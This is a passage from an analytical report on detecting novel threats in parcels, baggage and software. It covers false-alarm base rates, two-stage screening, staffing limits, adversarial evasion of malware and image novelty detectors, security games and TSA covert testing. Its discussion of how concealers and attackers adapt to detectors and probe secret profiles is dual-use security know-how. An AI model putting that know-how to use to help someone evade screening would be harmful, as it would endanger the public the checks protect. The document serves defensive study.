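| Moirae | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| CL-Malware | 85.9% | 16.1% |

Over the five years, Moirae caught slightly less malware than CL-Malware but raised about half as many false alarms. CL-Malware is the method by Chen, Ding and Wagner that Kamol and colleagues tested with monthly labels. Zeng and colleagues trained it only on the older apps, apparently without the updates it was designed to use.

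This is also not a proper time-split test for Moirae, because its language models are much newer than the apps and their training data could well include articles about malware from those years. A fairer test would use apps that first appeared after the models' training ended.

On another dataset, Moirae's detection rate was 83.6 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the final verdict and 93.3 percent when GLM-5.1 did, with the same model extracting the evidence in both cases. When Moirae used only the calls to the operating system, its detection rate fell to 54.5 percent, although 95 percent of its alarms were correct.

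Moirae typically processes between 100,000 and a million tokens (short pieces of text) for each app, on top of the two minutes in the emulator. VirusTotal receives about 1.8 million files a day, according to Kamol and colleagues, so a system like this makes more sense as a slow second check than as the first. But it would then receive only the files that a faster detector had found suspicious, so it couldn't catch new malware that the faster detector had passed as harmless.

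## How many false alarms does catching new threats cost?

Threats are so rare that even a good detector mostly flags harmless items. If 10 of 1,000,000 parcels contain a firearm, a detector like Griffin's, which flagged 90 percent of firearms and 18 percent of ordinary parcels, would raise 9 true alarms and about 180,000 false ones. About one alarm in 20,000 would be for a firearm. At two minutes per alarm, clearing them all would take about 6,000 staff hours, so an officer working full time on alarms would find a firearm about once every four months.

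An alarm makes a firearm five times likelier, but the chance was so low to begin with that it stays tiny. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about attacks on computer networks. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are true is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

where π is again the share of items that are threats, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are true. Lowering its detection rate to 70 percent only reduces that to 58 percent. Raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to 2 percent, even with perfect detection.

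For half of the parcel alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 111,000, which is 20,000 times lower than 18 percent. Almost every parcel the detector passes is harmless, but this is little reassurance, because about 99.999 percent of passed parcels would also be harmless if the detector never raised an alarm.

### Adding a second check

Few agencies would open 180,000 parcels based on one score. Suppose a second check keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones.

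| Stage | Firearms still flagged | Harmless parcels still flagged | Alarms per firearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 9 | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Both checks | 8.1 | 1,800 | 223 |

Searching the remaining parcels at two minutes each takes 60 hours instead of 6,000, and an officer now finds a firearm about once per shift. However, the expected number of missed firearms rises from 1 to 1.9. The second check also has to process all 180,000 alarms, which takes another 500 hours if an officer looks at each image for ten seconds.

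These assumptions are close to the results of an airport trial that the US Federal Aviation Administration began in 1995. The rates are secret, so the National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives them as percentages of the certification limits. In one test in San Francisco, the machine alone had 102 percent of the required detection rate and 150 percent of the permitted false alarm rate. After operators reviewed the alarms, the figures fell to 89 and 5 percent. So the operators kept about 87 percent of true alarms and dismissed about 97 percent of false ones. Blind tests also found that operators lowered the detection rate.

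A two-stage system can look better in an example than it would in use, because real threats may be much rarer. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) gives an invented example from air cargo in which a second stage raises the share of alarms that are true from 15 to 78 percent, while the detection rate falls only from 90 to 88 percent. In that example, 1 item in 100 contains a threat. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, as in the parcels, the same two stages would produce about 2,500 false alarms per million items, and only 1 alarm in 285 would be true.

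### When both checks make the same mistakes

A second check helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. If 5 percent of the false alarms come from products that resemble threats on both checks, and the second check dismisses only half of these, then 4,500 false alarms remain from these products and 1,710 from everything else. The total is 6,210 instead of 1,800.

The National Research Council's *Alternative Approaches for the Reduction of False Alarms* (2013) considers scanning the same bag several times. If each scan detects 90 percent of threats and raises false alarms on 20 percent of harmless bags, then flagging only bags that trigger alarms on at least three of five scans catches 99.1 percent of threats and flags 5.8 percent of harmless bags. This assumes that the scans err independently, which the report justifies on the grounds that bumps on the conveyor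 shift the bag between passes.

That seems optimistic. A jolt can separate two objects that the software had merged into one, but it doesn't change the density of a harmless item that resembles an explosive. In the worst case, every scan flags the same 20 percent of harmless bags and misses the same 10 percent of threats, so five scans are no better than one. Extra scans also won't help if the threat is an explosive outside the range that the machine is set to detect.

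Mass spectrometry and X-ray diffraction, which the same report discusses, measure different properties and so should make different mistakes. But for new threats, the second check must also recognise something unfamiliar. If it only looks for items on a list, it will dismiss the novelty detector's true alarms along with the false ones. The 90 percent in the table would then be far too high, and the agency might never find out, because it would have recorded those true alarms as false.

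### How many alarms can a line handle?

An agency can work out the false alarm rate it can afford from its traffic and staff. If s officers spend a share u of their time on alarms, each alarm takes t minutes, and n parcels arrive per hour, then the false alarm rate must satisfy

F ≤ 60su / (nt)

Two officers who spend two minutes on each alarm and are available 80 percent of the time can check 48 alarms an hour. At 1,000 parcels an hour, they can handle a false alarm rate of at most 4.8 percent. True alarms are too rare to affect this limit. A false alarm rate of 18 percent would keep six officers busy without a pause.

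The slack is necessary because alarms come at irregular intervals. In the simplest queueing model, with one officer and random arrivals, the average wait before an inspection starts is tu/(1 − u), where t is the average inspection time and u is the share of time the officer is busy. With two-minute inspections, the wait is 8 minutes if the officer is busy 80 percent of the time and 38 minutes at 95 percent. Traffic also has peaks, and if it doubles for an hour, the alarm rate that staff can handle halves to 2.4 percent. Phoenix-Mesa Gateway Airport's *Basis of Design Report* (2024) therefore plans equipment for the busiest ten minutes, with an allowance for surges. In the system the airport is replacing, bags routinely back up to the ticket counters at busy times.

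Calculations are harder for real checkpoints because staff and equipment depend on each other. For example, a test for explosive traces slows the line only if it takes staff away from searching bags and a backlog builds up, according to *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA. Sterchi and Schwaninger therefore simulated a checkpoint with 15 false alarm rates and three durations for resolving an alarm, running each combination for 200 simulated hours.

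False alarms can be expensive even when they don't slow the line. TSA estimated that each percentage point in the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, according to the National Academies committee on checked baggage.

### Why a good average score can mislead

AUROC averages performance over every possible false alarm rate, including rates too high for any screening line to use. Two very different detectors can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A scores 90 percent of threats above every harmless parcel, but scores the other 10 percent no differently from harmless parcels. Detector B gives all threats scores spread evenly across the range of the most unusual tenth of harmless parcels.

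| False alarm rate | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 100% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% |

B is better for an agency that can search a tenth of its parcels, but nearly useless for one that can search only a thousandth.

A single published pair of detection and false alarm rates doesn't show how a detector would perform at lower false alarm rates either. If the detector's scores for firearms and for ordinary parcels followed bell curves of equal width, a detector that matched Griffin's 90 percent detection rate and 18 percent false alarm rate would detect about 45 percent of firearms at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and 19 percent at 0.1 percent. The real figures could be much better or worse, depending on whether the detector is more like A or B. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a test needs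 about 300,000 harmless parcels, even if none of them raises an alarm.

In the published results Axelsson reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times the target of 1 in 100,000, while the best signature-based system came close to it. Those systems are now very old, but the target depends on how rare attacks are, so better software doesn't make it less strict.

### New products and old thresholds

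A threshold set on last year's harmless parcels gives the intended false alarm rate only while parcels stay similar. Suppose a new gadget appears in 1 percent of parcels, and 30 percent of those set off both checks. Canale's malware classifier would have sent harmless files built with unfamiliar tools to a sandbox at about that rate. The gadget would add 3,000 false alarms per million parcels, which is a small increase on 180,000 but would more than double the 1,800 that remain after the second check. One popular product can therefore disrupt the line more when an agency has already reduced its false alarms.

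Collecting harmless examples over a full year helps with seasonal goods, but not with something that went on sale last week. If a new product causes false alarms, the agency can raise the threshold, which lowers the detection rate for all threats, or confirm that the product is harmless and add it to the model. This is easier for antivirus companies handling software updates, because an analyst's decision to clear a file applies to every identical copy, whereas two parcels containing the same gadget may differ in their other contents.

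Laboratory tests can easily miss this problem. In an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, intrusion detectors did much worse on unfamiliar attacks, but their false alarm rates didn't rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless traffic. Such a test favours a detector whose definition of normal traffic is too narrow.

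The machine in the San Francisco trial had passed certification with a false alarm rate at 90 percent of the permitted limit, but on real passengers' bags its rate was 150 percent of the limit. Differences in what people packed may explain some of the increase, but nobody can say how much. The National Academies committee found that later machines recorded data on false alarms and their causes, but that nobody collected or analysed the data comprehensively.

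### What officers do when most alarms are false

Even if people have time to check every alarm, they may stop taking alarms seriously. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated X-ray images with help from an explosives detector. When the detector had a false alarm rate of 20 percent and only 30 percent of its alarms were true, the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. Even that share of true alarms is far higher than one in 20,000.

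Evidence from network security is less clear. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gave one group of participants alarms that were 50 percent false and another group alarms that were 86 percent false. The second group's precision was 47 percent lower and they took 40 percent longer, but they were not significantly worse at recognising real attacks. The drop in precision may not reflect worse judgement, because an analyst who confirms 80 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 20 percent of false alarms would have a precision of 80 percent in the first group and 39 percent in the second. The slower work is better evidence that the false alarms did harm.

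False alarms can also distract screeners from a different threat in the same bag. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), professional screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives while a simulated explosives detector marked suspicious areas. They missed more knives when the detector had marked a harmless area elsewhere in the bag. Knife detection differed by about 8 percentage points between conditions, while bomb detection stayed between 90 and 93 percent. A novelty detector that marks an odd but harmless object could plausibly have the same effect.

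Threats appeared in 24 percent of the images in that experiment. At airports, the figure is about 2 to 4 percent, even counting the artificial threats added to keep screeners alert, so Huegli and colleagues expect the distraction to be worse in real work. They recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a secondary search, rather than letting the first screener dismiss the alarm. This removes the temptation to ignore alarms, but it also removes the quick review that dismissed about 97 percent of false alarms in San Francisco. The policy is reasonable for a scanner with a false alarm rate below 5 percent, which they think CT machines for cabin bags could soon achieve. At an 18 percent rate, it would require 180,000 searches per million bags.

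### Dividing a fixed number of alarms

An agency that can handle 10,000 false alarms per million parcels has to divide them between a detector for known threats and a novelty detector. For the known-threat detector, the table uses Griffin's figures for firearms in cargo containers, which are 95 percent detection with a false alarm on 1 container in 120. The novelty detector is the parcel anomaly detector. The table assumes that the scores follow bell curves as before, each detector catches only its own kind of threat, and their false alarms don't overlap.

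| False alarms, known / novelty | Known threats caught | New threats caught | Caught out of 10, if 1 is new | Caught out of 10, if 5 are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 / 0 | 96% | 0% | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 95% | 25% | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 93% | 35% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| 2,000 / 8,000 | 88% | 42% | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The exact numbers depend on those assumptions, but the pattern makes sense. The known-threat detector has already caught nearly everything it can, so allowing it a fifth fewer false alarms lowers its detection rate by only about one percentage point. Allowing the novelty detector those false alarms instead lets it catch a quarter of the new threats. Beyond that first fifth, the best division depends on how many threats are new, which the agency can't learn from its records because they leave out the threats it missed. Giving the novelty detector a small share of the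 false alarms looks sensible in both cases, but a large share is worthwhile only if new threats are common or unusually harmful.

Counting alarms also makes the novelty detector look better than it is. An officer with a firearm alarm knows what to look for, while a novelty alarm may only indicate that something in the parcel is odd, so it probably takes longer to clear. Novelty alarms are also less likely to be correct. With the 8,000/2,000 split and one threat in ten being new, about 1 in 900 known-threat alarms is correct, compared with 1 in 8,000 novelty alarms. Officers who can see which detector raised the alarm would soon learn to ignore novelty alarms, so these may need a mandatory search even if known-threat alarms don't.

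Another option is to use the novelty detector only on parcels that other information marks as risky. Under the same assumptions, allowing 10,000 false alarms across all parcels would catch 45 percent of new threats. Allowing the same number within a selected tenth of parcels raises the false alarm rate to 10 percent and catches 82 percent of the new threats in that tenth. This catches more new threats overall only if the selected tenth contains more than about 55 percent of them, which would be hard to achieve with information based on past smuggling.

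Reducing false alarms from the detector for known threats may be the easiest way to free up capacity for novelty alarms. The National Academies committee expected that reducing the false alarms of airport machines would make it possible to detect additional explosives.

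## What happens when the concealer adapts to the screen?

Held-out-class tests tend to overstate how well a detector protects against new threats, because nobody selected the held-out threats to evade the detector. A concealer who selects a threat for that purpose can escape detection much more often than the test's average suggests.

Suppose smugglers have five ways of concealing an object. A scanner detects three of them 95 percent of the time, the fourth 90 percent and the fifth 40 percent. If a test uses all five equally often, the average detection rate is 83 percent. A concealer who learns the rates will use only the fifth method, so the miss rate will rise from 17 to 60 percent, although the scanner hasn't changed.

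The average is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. Raising one of the 95s to 100 adds a point to the average but doesn't improve detection of this concealer. Raising the 40 to 60 improves it by 20 points, though the average rises by only four.

Smugglers don't even need to know the rates. Suppose each one picks a method at random and keeps using it until caught. The scanner catches 83 percent of first attempts, 56 percent of second attempts and 42 percent of third attempts, because most of the smugglers not yet caught are using the method it detects worst. This wouldn't show in seizure records, because on first attempts that method accounts for under 10 percent of the seizures, even though it accounts for 71 percent of the misses.

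Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, define a score for the worst case instead of the average:

R(f) = max over all a with ‖a‖ = α of E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

In this model, half the items are ordinary, and the unfamiliar ones cluster around a point that can lie in any direction at a fixed distance from them. If developers train the detector on one tight cluster of stand-ins for the unknown, the worst-case error rate is 50 percent, because the real threats can sit on the opposite side, where the detector passes them all. If the stand-ins completely surround the ordinary items, the worst-case error rate is zero. That supports training on varied stand-ins, but the result assumes that threats stay at the fixed distance, and a concealer would rather move them closer to the ordinary items.

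### What the concealer has to preserve

A concealer works under two constraints. The threat must still work after the changes, and it must look ordinary to the scanner. How much the second is worth follows from a limit on every detector, however clever. If p is the distribution of measurements for harmless items and q the distribution for concealed threats, then

D − F ≤ ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

where D and F are again the detection and false alarm rates. The right-hand side, called the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a line that can afford false alarms on 1 percent of items can catch at most 11 percent of threats. At a distance of zero, the detector does no better than choosing items at random.

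An anomaly detector can do worse than random selection. In the earlier parcel example, it flags almost none of the threats clustered around (1, 0.5), so officers would catch more of them by opening the same number of parcels at random.

A concealer usually can't make a threat identical to a harmless item, because the threat still has to work. A weapon has to be made of something, and a malicious program has to do its damage at some point. But the remaining differences help with detection only if the scanner measures them.

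How close a concealer gets to evading a detector also depends on access to it. Someone with a copy can test changes in private, and can tell whether each change helped if the detector gives a numerical score, but learns much less from a yes or no. A smuggler normally finds out only whether the parcel arrived, and a failed attempt means losing the goods and perhaps being arrested. Concealers should therefore adapt more slowly at a border than on a computer, though slow adaptation can still matter.

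### Attacks on the novelty detectors themselves

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) ran such a test on novelty detectors for photographs in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, the ten-class collection that Liu and colleagues used for their energy score. An attacker with full access made small changes to unfamiliar images so they would score as familiar. The table gives the AUROC for three limits on how much a pixel's brightness could change, on a scale of 0 to 255.

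| Detector | Change of up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy score | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| ROSS, using the energy score | 80.6% | 70.0% | 51.2% |
| ROSS, using its best score | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

At the largest limit, the altered image got a more familiar energy score than the genuinely familiar image in about 97 percent of pairs. Liu and colleagues had measured 91.9 percent for the energy score on unaltered images, in a somewhat different test.

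Stoica and colleagues propose a defence called ROSS, which makes 25 noisy copies of an image, takes their median score and checks how much the scores vary, since scores for unfamiliar images tend to be less stable. This helps a great deal, but the resulting 51 to 59 percent is still close to guessing. The attack in these tests targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS's final one, so an attacker who took ROSS into account might do better.

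Reversing the attack to make familiar images look strange reduced the energy score's AUROC to 20.8 percent at the largest limit. In screening, this would cause many false alarms.

A detector can look much more robust when the attacker ignores it. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested whether a novelty detector attached to an image classifier could flag images altered to fool the classifier. They state that their attacks did not adapt to the detector. On one of the four networks, the energy score's AUROC ranged from 55 to 63 percent over ten attacks. The TriScore method, which combines three signs of novelty, ranged from 58 to 71 percent, and its average was better than those of 15 other methods on all four networks. Combining signals seems sensible, but these results don't show how well it works against attacks that adapt to the detector.

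*Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, 2021) reports a similar gap in malware detection. Li built 24 Android detectors by combining four existing ones with six ways of estimating uncertainty. The estimates helped when the data shifted but failed on malware that someone had altered to evade detection.

Some papers confusingly use "evasion" both for malware altered to get past a detector and for malware the detector misses because it is new. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2024) reports an evasion rate below 5 percent for malware from unseen families and describes this as robustness against evasion attempts. But the test used families left out of training, and nobody had altered the files to evade the detector.

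Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a detector of this general type, which copes with drift by aligning older files with a few labelled newer ones. An attacker with full access who could change the detector's numerical inputs succeeded every time. An attacker who could only query the detector and had to produce working programs succeeded 13 percent of the time. The two constraints therefore protect the defender to some extent, although the attackers also differed in what they knew.

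Retraining on altered examples cut the success rates to as little as 3.2 percent for the attack on inputs and 5.1 percent for the attack with working programs. But defences trained against one attack didn't protect against the other. A more thorough version of the defence against the working-program attack lowered that attack's success rate by about two more percentage points, to 3.2 percent, but it also reduced malware detection by 32 to 44 percent.

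### The SaTML 2025 competition

*Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes three separate tests for the same kind of detector, which can show whether a detector that does well on one also does well on another. The competition was part of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), held in Denmark in April 2025, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*.

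Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. In the feature track, an attacker who knew which features the detector used, and could query it without limit, changed up to 100 entries in the list of features describing each malicious app. In the app track, the attacker knew neither the detector nor its features, and changed the apps themselves while keeping them working. Both tracks used 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022 and excluded any detector that flagged more than 1 percent of harmless apps. The drift track had no attacker; it tested detectors on four successive sets of apps from 2020 to 2022 and summarised their F1 scores over time.

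*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports the results. The table ranks only these five detectors, and DeepTrust was not an official entrant in the app track.

| Detector | Detection, no attack | Detection, feature track | Detection, app track | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% (1st) | 77.7% (not entered) | 0.782 (2nd) |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% (2nd) | 11.7% (2nd) | 0.771 (3rd) |
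| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% (3rd) | 4.9% (3rd) | 0.760 (4th) |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% (4th) | 35.8% (1st) | 0.616 (5th) |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.0% (5th) | 3.8% (4th) | 0.793 (1st) |

DREBIN, a simple linear classifier from 2014 that the organisers included as a baseline, beat every other detector on drift but came last under both attacks. Anyone who chose a detector by its time-split result would have picked DREBIN, which missed every malicious app in the feature track.

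The rank correlation between the feature track and the drift track is zero, but five detectors are too few for that to mean much. Without DREBIN, the other four finish in the same order on both. The rankings on the two attack tracks show no clear relationship either. C-PCT, a neural network designed to learn from new data without forgetting the old, was nearly useless on the feature track but came first on the app track.

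DeepTrust did well on all three, but with up to 100 changes in each case, it detected 77.7 percent of altered apps and only 19.9 percent of altered feature lists. The attacker in the app track had less information and had to keep the apps working, and the results don't show which of these mattered more. Some altered feature lists may not correspond to any app that could exist. Against an informed attacker who has to keep the apps working, DeepTrust's detection rate would probably fall somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

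### No adaptive tests for X-rays or cargo

No one appears to have published a test of a novelty detector for baggage, parcels or cargo against an opponent who adapts to it. Bhowmik and colleagues describe their opponent as someone who may change strategy to avoid detection, but their experiments used a fixed set of labelled anomalies. The detection rates given earlier for unfamiliar guns therefore have no equivalent for smugglers who know the system.

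Ordinary X-ray detectors for known items are vulnerable to deliberate physical changes. *X-Adv* (2023) found this weakness even in commercial systems, and *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) still notes it. Human inspectors remain a further obstacle for the concealer.

Cargo researchers sometimes report results on "adversarial" examples, by which they mean difficult cases they made themselves. *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016) reports a detection rate of 99.3 percent on stream-of-commerce images and 90 percent on synthetic images of small objects in empty containers. The test set in *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* includes cars partly or completely covered by other goods. These cases are harder than an average container, but nobody revised them after seeing what the detector missed.

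A proper adaptive test would be slow and expensive, since someone has to build, pack and scan each new attempt. Publishing one could also help smugglers. The lack of such tests is understandable, but that doesn't make the existing figures more reassuring.

### Combining detectors that fail differently

DeepTrust's main defence is to make the attacker deal with two neural networks that have learned different things. It trains one network heavily on altered malware and the other only lightly. If the heavily trained network gives an app a high enough score, DeepTrust raises an alarm at once. Otherwise the app goes to the lightly trained network, which can also raise an alarm. If that network classifies the app as harmless, an anomaly detector determines whether DeepTrust accepts that result or goes back to the heavily trained network's score.

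Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea by pairing an ordinary network with one trained on altered malware. These are the results after 25 feature changes:

| Arrangement | Detection rate | False alarm rate, unaltered apps |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on altered malware, alone | 31% | 1.1% |
| Average of both networks' scores | 21% | 0.5% |
| Both networks in sequence | 40% | 1.7% |

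Averaging made things worse, presumably because the attacker could lower the average by fooling the weaker network. With the thresholds in this experiment, the sequence raises an alarm whenever either network would, so the attacker has to fool both. The second check in the firearm example, by contrast, could only cancel alarms.

The false alarms add up too, so part of the improvement comes from flagging more apps. After 100 changes, the sequence detected 10.6 percent, barely more than the 10.0 percent that the trained network detected alone. With another trained network, the sequence gave no improvement after 25 changes. The approach seems worthwhile, but there is a limit to how different two networks can be when they use the same list of features.

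Defenders can also adapt after an attack. In *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time*, Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025) repeated the same tests at five intervals and found that antivirus products adapted quickly to techniques for hiding malware. But the new signatures were often poor, and some products began flagging the harmless app used to hide the malware, even when it contained none. Responding quickly to a new method of concealment can therefore increase false alarms on legitimate products.

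### How much does secrecy help?

Keeping a detector secret slows down attackers trying to learn its weak points, but it also excludes outside experts who might find them first. Researchers bought a surplus Secure 1000, a body scanner that US airports stopped using in 2013, and tested it in a laboratory. According to UC San Diego, the official evaluation was secret, and the machine could not withstand attackers who studied it and adapted. Hovav Shacham, a computer scientist there, recommended rigorous public testing by independent experts, instead of secret tests or alongside them.

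People can also infer a secret rule from its effects. From 1999, US airports used the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) to choose passengers for extra searches by comparing their data with a secret profile. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pointed out that passengers know when they have had an extra search. A group could therefore send its members on harmless trips to learn which of them the profile overlooked.

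They assumed that an extra search catches an attacker 75 percent of the time and the basic check 25 percent of the time, and that the airport can search 8 percent of passengers. If it chooses them all at random, it catches 29 percent of attackers. With CAPS, they assumed that 2 percent are random and the profile selects the rest. If C is the chance that the profile selects the attacker, the share of attackers caught is

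0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 − C) = 0.26 + 0.5C

Profiling does better than random selection if the profile has more than a 6 percent chance of selecting the attacker. But if the group has found a member whom the profile never selects, that chance is zero and the airport catches the attacker 26 percent of the time. In simulations, CAPS fell behind random selection after four trial trips without an extra search, even when the profile was good at separating attackers from other passengers on average. This is the same problem as with the five methods of concealment, except that the group chooses among people instead of methods.

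The difference between 29 and 26 percent is small, though, and the 75 and 25 percent figures are arbitrary. Improving the basic check may matter more in practice. If it caught 40 percent instead of 25, the random system would catch 43 percent overall, a far larger gain than any from choosing between profiling and random selection.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that trial trips can also discourage an attack. In their example, the basic check catches 20 percent of attackers, the extra search catches 85 percent, and the profile selects a lone attacker for the extra search 60 percent of the time. The attacker gives up if the chance of success is below 25 percent. Without a trial trip, the chance is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 41 percent, so the attack goes ahead. With a trial trip, an attacker who is selected gives up, because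 the chance of success would be only 15 percent, and the overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent.

That is a fair point, but it depends heavily on the attackers acting alone. If a group has two members and the profile rates them independently, the chance that it overlooks at least one is 64 percent, and the group's chance of success after trial trips rises to 51 percent. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that the ratings would be independent, since intelligence agencies may recognise connections between members. According to both papers, improving the basic check is usually the better investment, because everyone goes through it.

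### Making checks unpredictable

Random checks avoid the problem with secret rules, because a concealer who knows the full policy still doesn't know who will be checked. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes strategies in which the defender's policy must be both random and announced. It also cites an argument that uniform random selection can beat some kinds of risk-weighted selection, because weighting leads officers to check the same people repeatedly.

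The agency still has to decide how many checks to make in each place. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) distinguishes catching as much contraband as possible from making the lowest detection rate as high as possible, which is the goal against an adversary who adapts. Suppose two ports each receive 1,000 parcels a day. Scanners detect 80 percent of threats at port A and 40 percent at port B, and nine in ten smugglers currently use port A. Officers have time to open 200 randomly chosen parcels a day, and they find any threat inside the parcels they open.

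| Where officers open parcels | Detection rate, port A | Detection rate, port B | Caught, current smugglers | Caught, if all use port B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port A | 84% | 40% | 79.6% | 40% |
| Port B | 80% | 52% | 77.2% | 52% |

Based on past smuggling, port A is the better place to search. Moving the searches to port B loses 2.4 percentage points if no smugglers adapt, but gains 12 if they all do.

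Game theorists model this adaptation as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a random policy and the attacker observes it before choosing the best response. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that Los Angeles International Airport has used a system of this kind, ARMOR, since 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The TSA tested another, GUARDS, for security inside airports.

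A threat screening game applies the model to passengers. As *AI for Social Impact* (2020) explains, the adversary poses as a passenger and chooses when to arrive, while the airport divides its equipment, which works at different speeds, among everyone in the queue. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for the policy π that solves

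maximise V(π), subject to P_θ U_θ(π, a) ≥ −ψ_θ for every attack a and every θ

V is higher when delays are shorter, θ is a type of adversary, P_θ is the probability of that type, U_θ is the defender's result against it, and ψ_θ is the largest expected loss the airport will accept. The method keeps the queue moving as fast as it can while guaranteeing a minimum level of protection against every attack in the model.

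The guarantee covers only attacks that the model includes with the right detection rates. If smugglers find a sixth way to conceal an object, the calculation doesn't include it. A full random search can still find the object if the officer recognises it.

Large airports have also been a computational problem. A leading method from 2016 could handle 110 flights an hour, but Atlanta can have 220, according to *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), which offers a faster method. Attackers may not behave as the model assumes, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate doubts about whether the Stackelberg model fits every case. In experiments described in *Human-Agent Decision-making*, defenders did better when the model allowed for attackers who don't choose perfectly. This was true whether novices or security experts played the attackers.

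### Moving to another route

A concealer can also avoid a strong check. Suppose 100 smugglers use a port that catches half of them. New scanners raise its detection rate to 90 percent, and 80 of the smugglers move to a border crossing that catches 40 percent. The port now catches 18 and the crossing 32, for a total of 50, the same as before. Seizures at the port have fallen by almost two thirds, which officials there could easily mistake for deterrence.

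Chakrabarti and Strauss describe two cases in which attackers exploited a weak point. Ahmed Ressam, whom US customs officers caught with explosives in December 1999, chose Los Angeles International Airport as his target after noticing on an earlier trip that security seemed lax. Seven of the nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 used Virginia's loose rules to get false driving licences.

These cases show that attackers compare defences, but they do not show how many attackers change route when one defence improves. Martonosi and Barnett warn that deterring an attack on an aircraft might only lead to an attack elsewhere, but do not estimate how often this happens. To measure this, an agency would have to strengthen checks at some crossings and estimate smuggling at all crossings before and after the change, including the smuggling it failed to detect.

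## What do covert tests tell a program about its misses?

In a covert test, an undercover tester tries to get a simulated threat past a working screening line. The agency knows about every threat in the test, so it can count the ones it misses. It can't do that from seizure records, which cover only the threats it caught. However, the result applies only to the threats the testers chose, packed the way they packed them. To estimate how many real threats get through, the agency needs another method, such as random inspection.

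### From scenario to score

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) audited two TSA offices that ran covert tests at US airports. One, Inspection, looks for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the equipment and the procedures. The other, Security Operations, tests only whether officers follow the existing procedures. Both start by writing a scenario that specifies the threat item and whether it will go on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in a checked bag.

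Inspection chooses airports at random so that it can apply the results to airports nationwide. Specialists at headquarters build the threat items and pack them the same way each time, and every tester has a cover story for the trip. The team tells the airport's TSA director about the test only just before it starts. It then tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because word spreads as soon as officers at one checkpoint realise they are being tested. The analysts also decide beforehand which results to discard, such as those from an officer who has already been tested with the same item.

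A covert test counts as a detection if officers recognise the threat and keep it out of the secure area. This is stricter than counting alarms. Fortune (2015), citing ABC News, describes a tester who set off a metal detector but got through because the officers' search didn't find the fake explosive. The metal detector's developers could call that a success, but it counts as a miss in the covert test.

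After a covert test, the testers go over the result with the officers, and any officer who failed must complete extra training. In Security Operations' tests, the testers also record which step went wrong and why, choosing among three causes: the officer didn't know the procedure, performed it badly or didn't treat it as important enough. GAO found that testers tended to pick one of these by default after ruling out the other two. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether a threat got through than of why it did.

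### Threats that exist only on the screen

Threat image projection is a much cheaper test. Software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the officer raises an alarm, the software reveals that the threat was fictional. If the officer clears the bag, the software reports the miss. European Union rules also allow the software to display a stored image of a whole bag with a threat inside.

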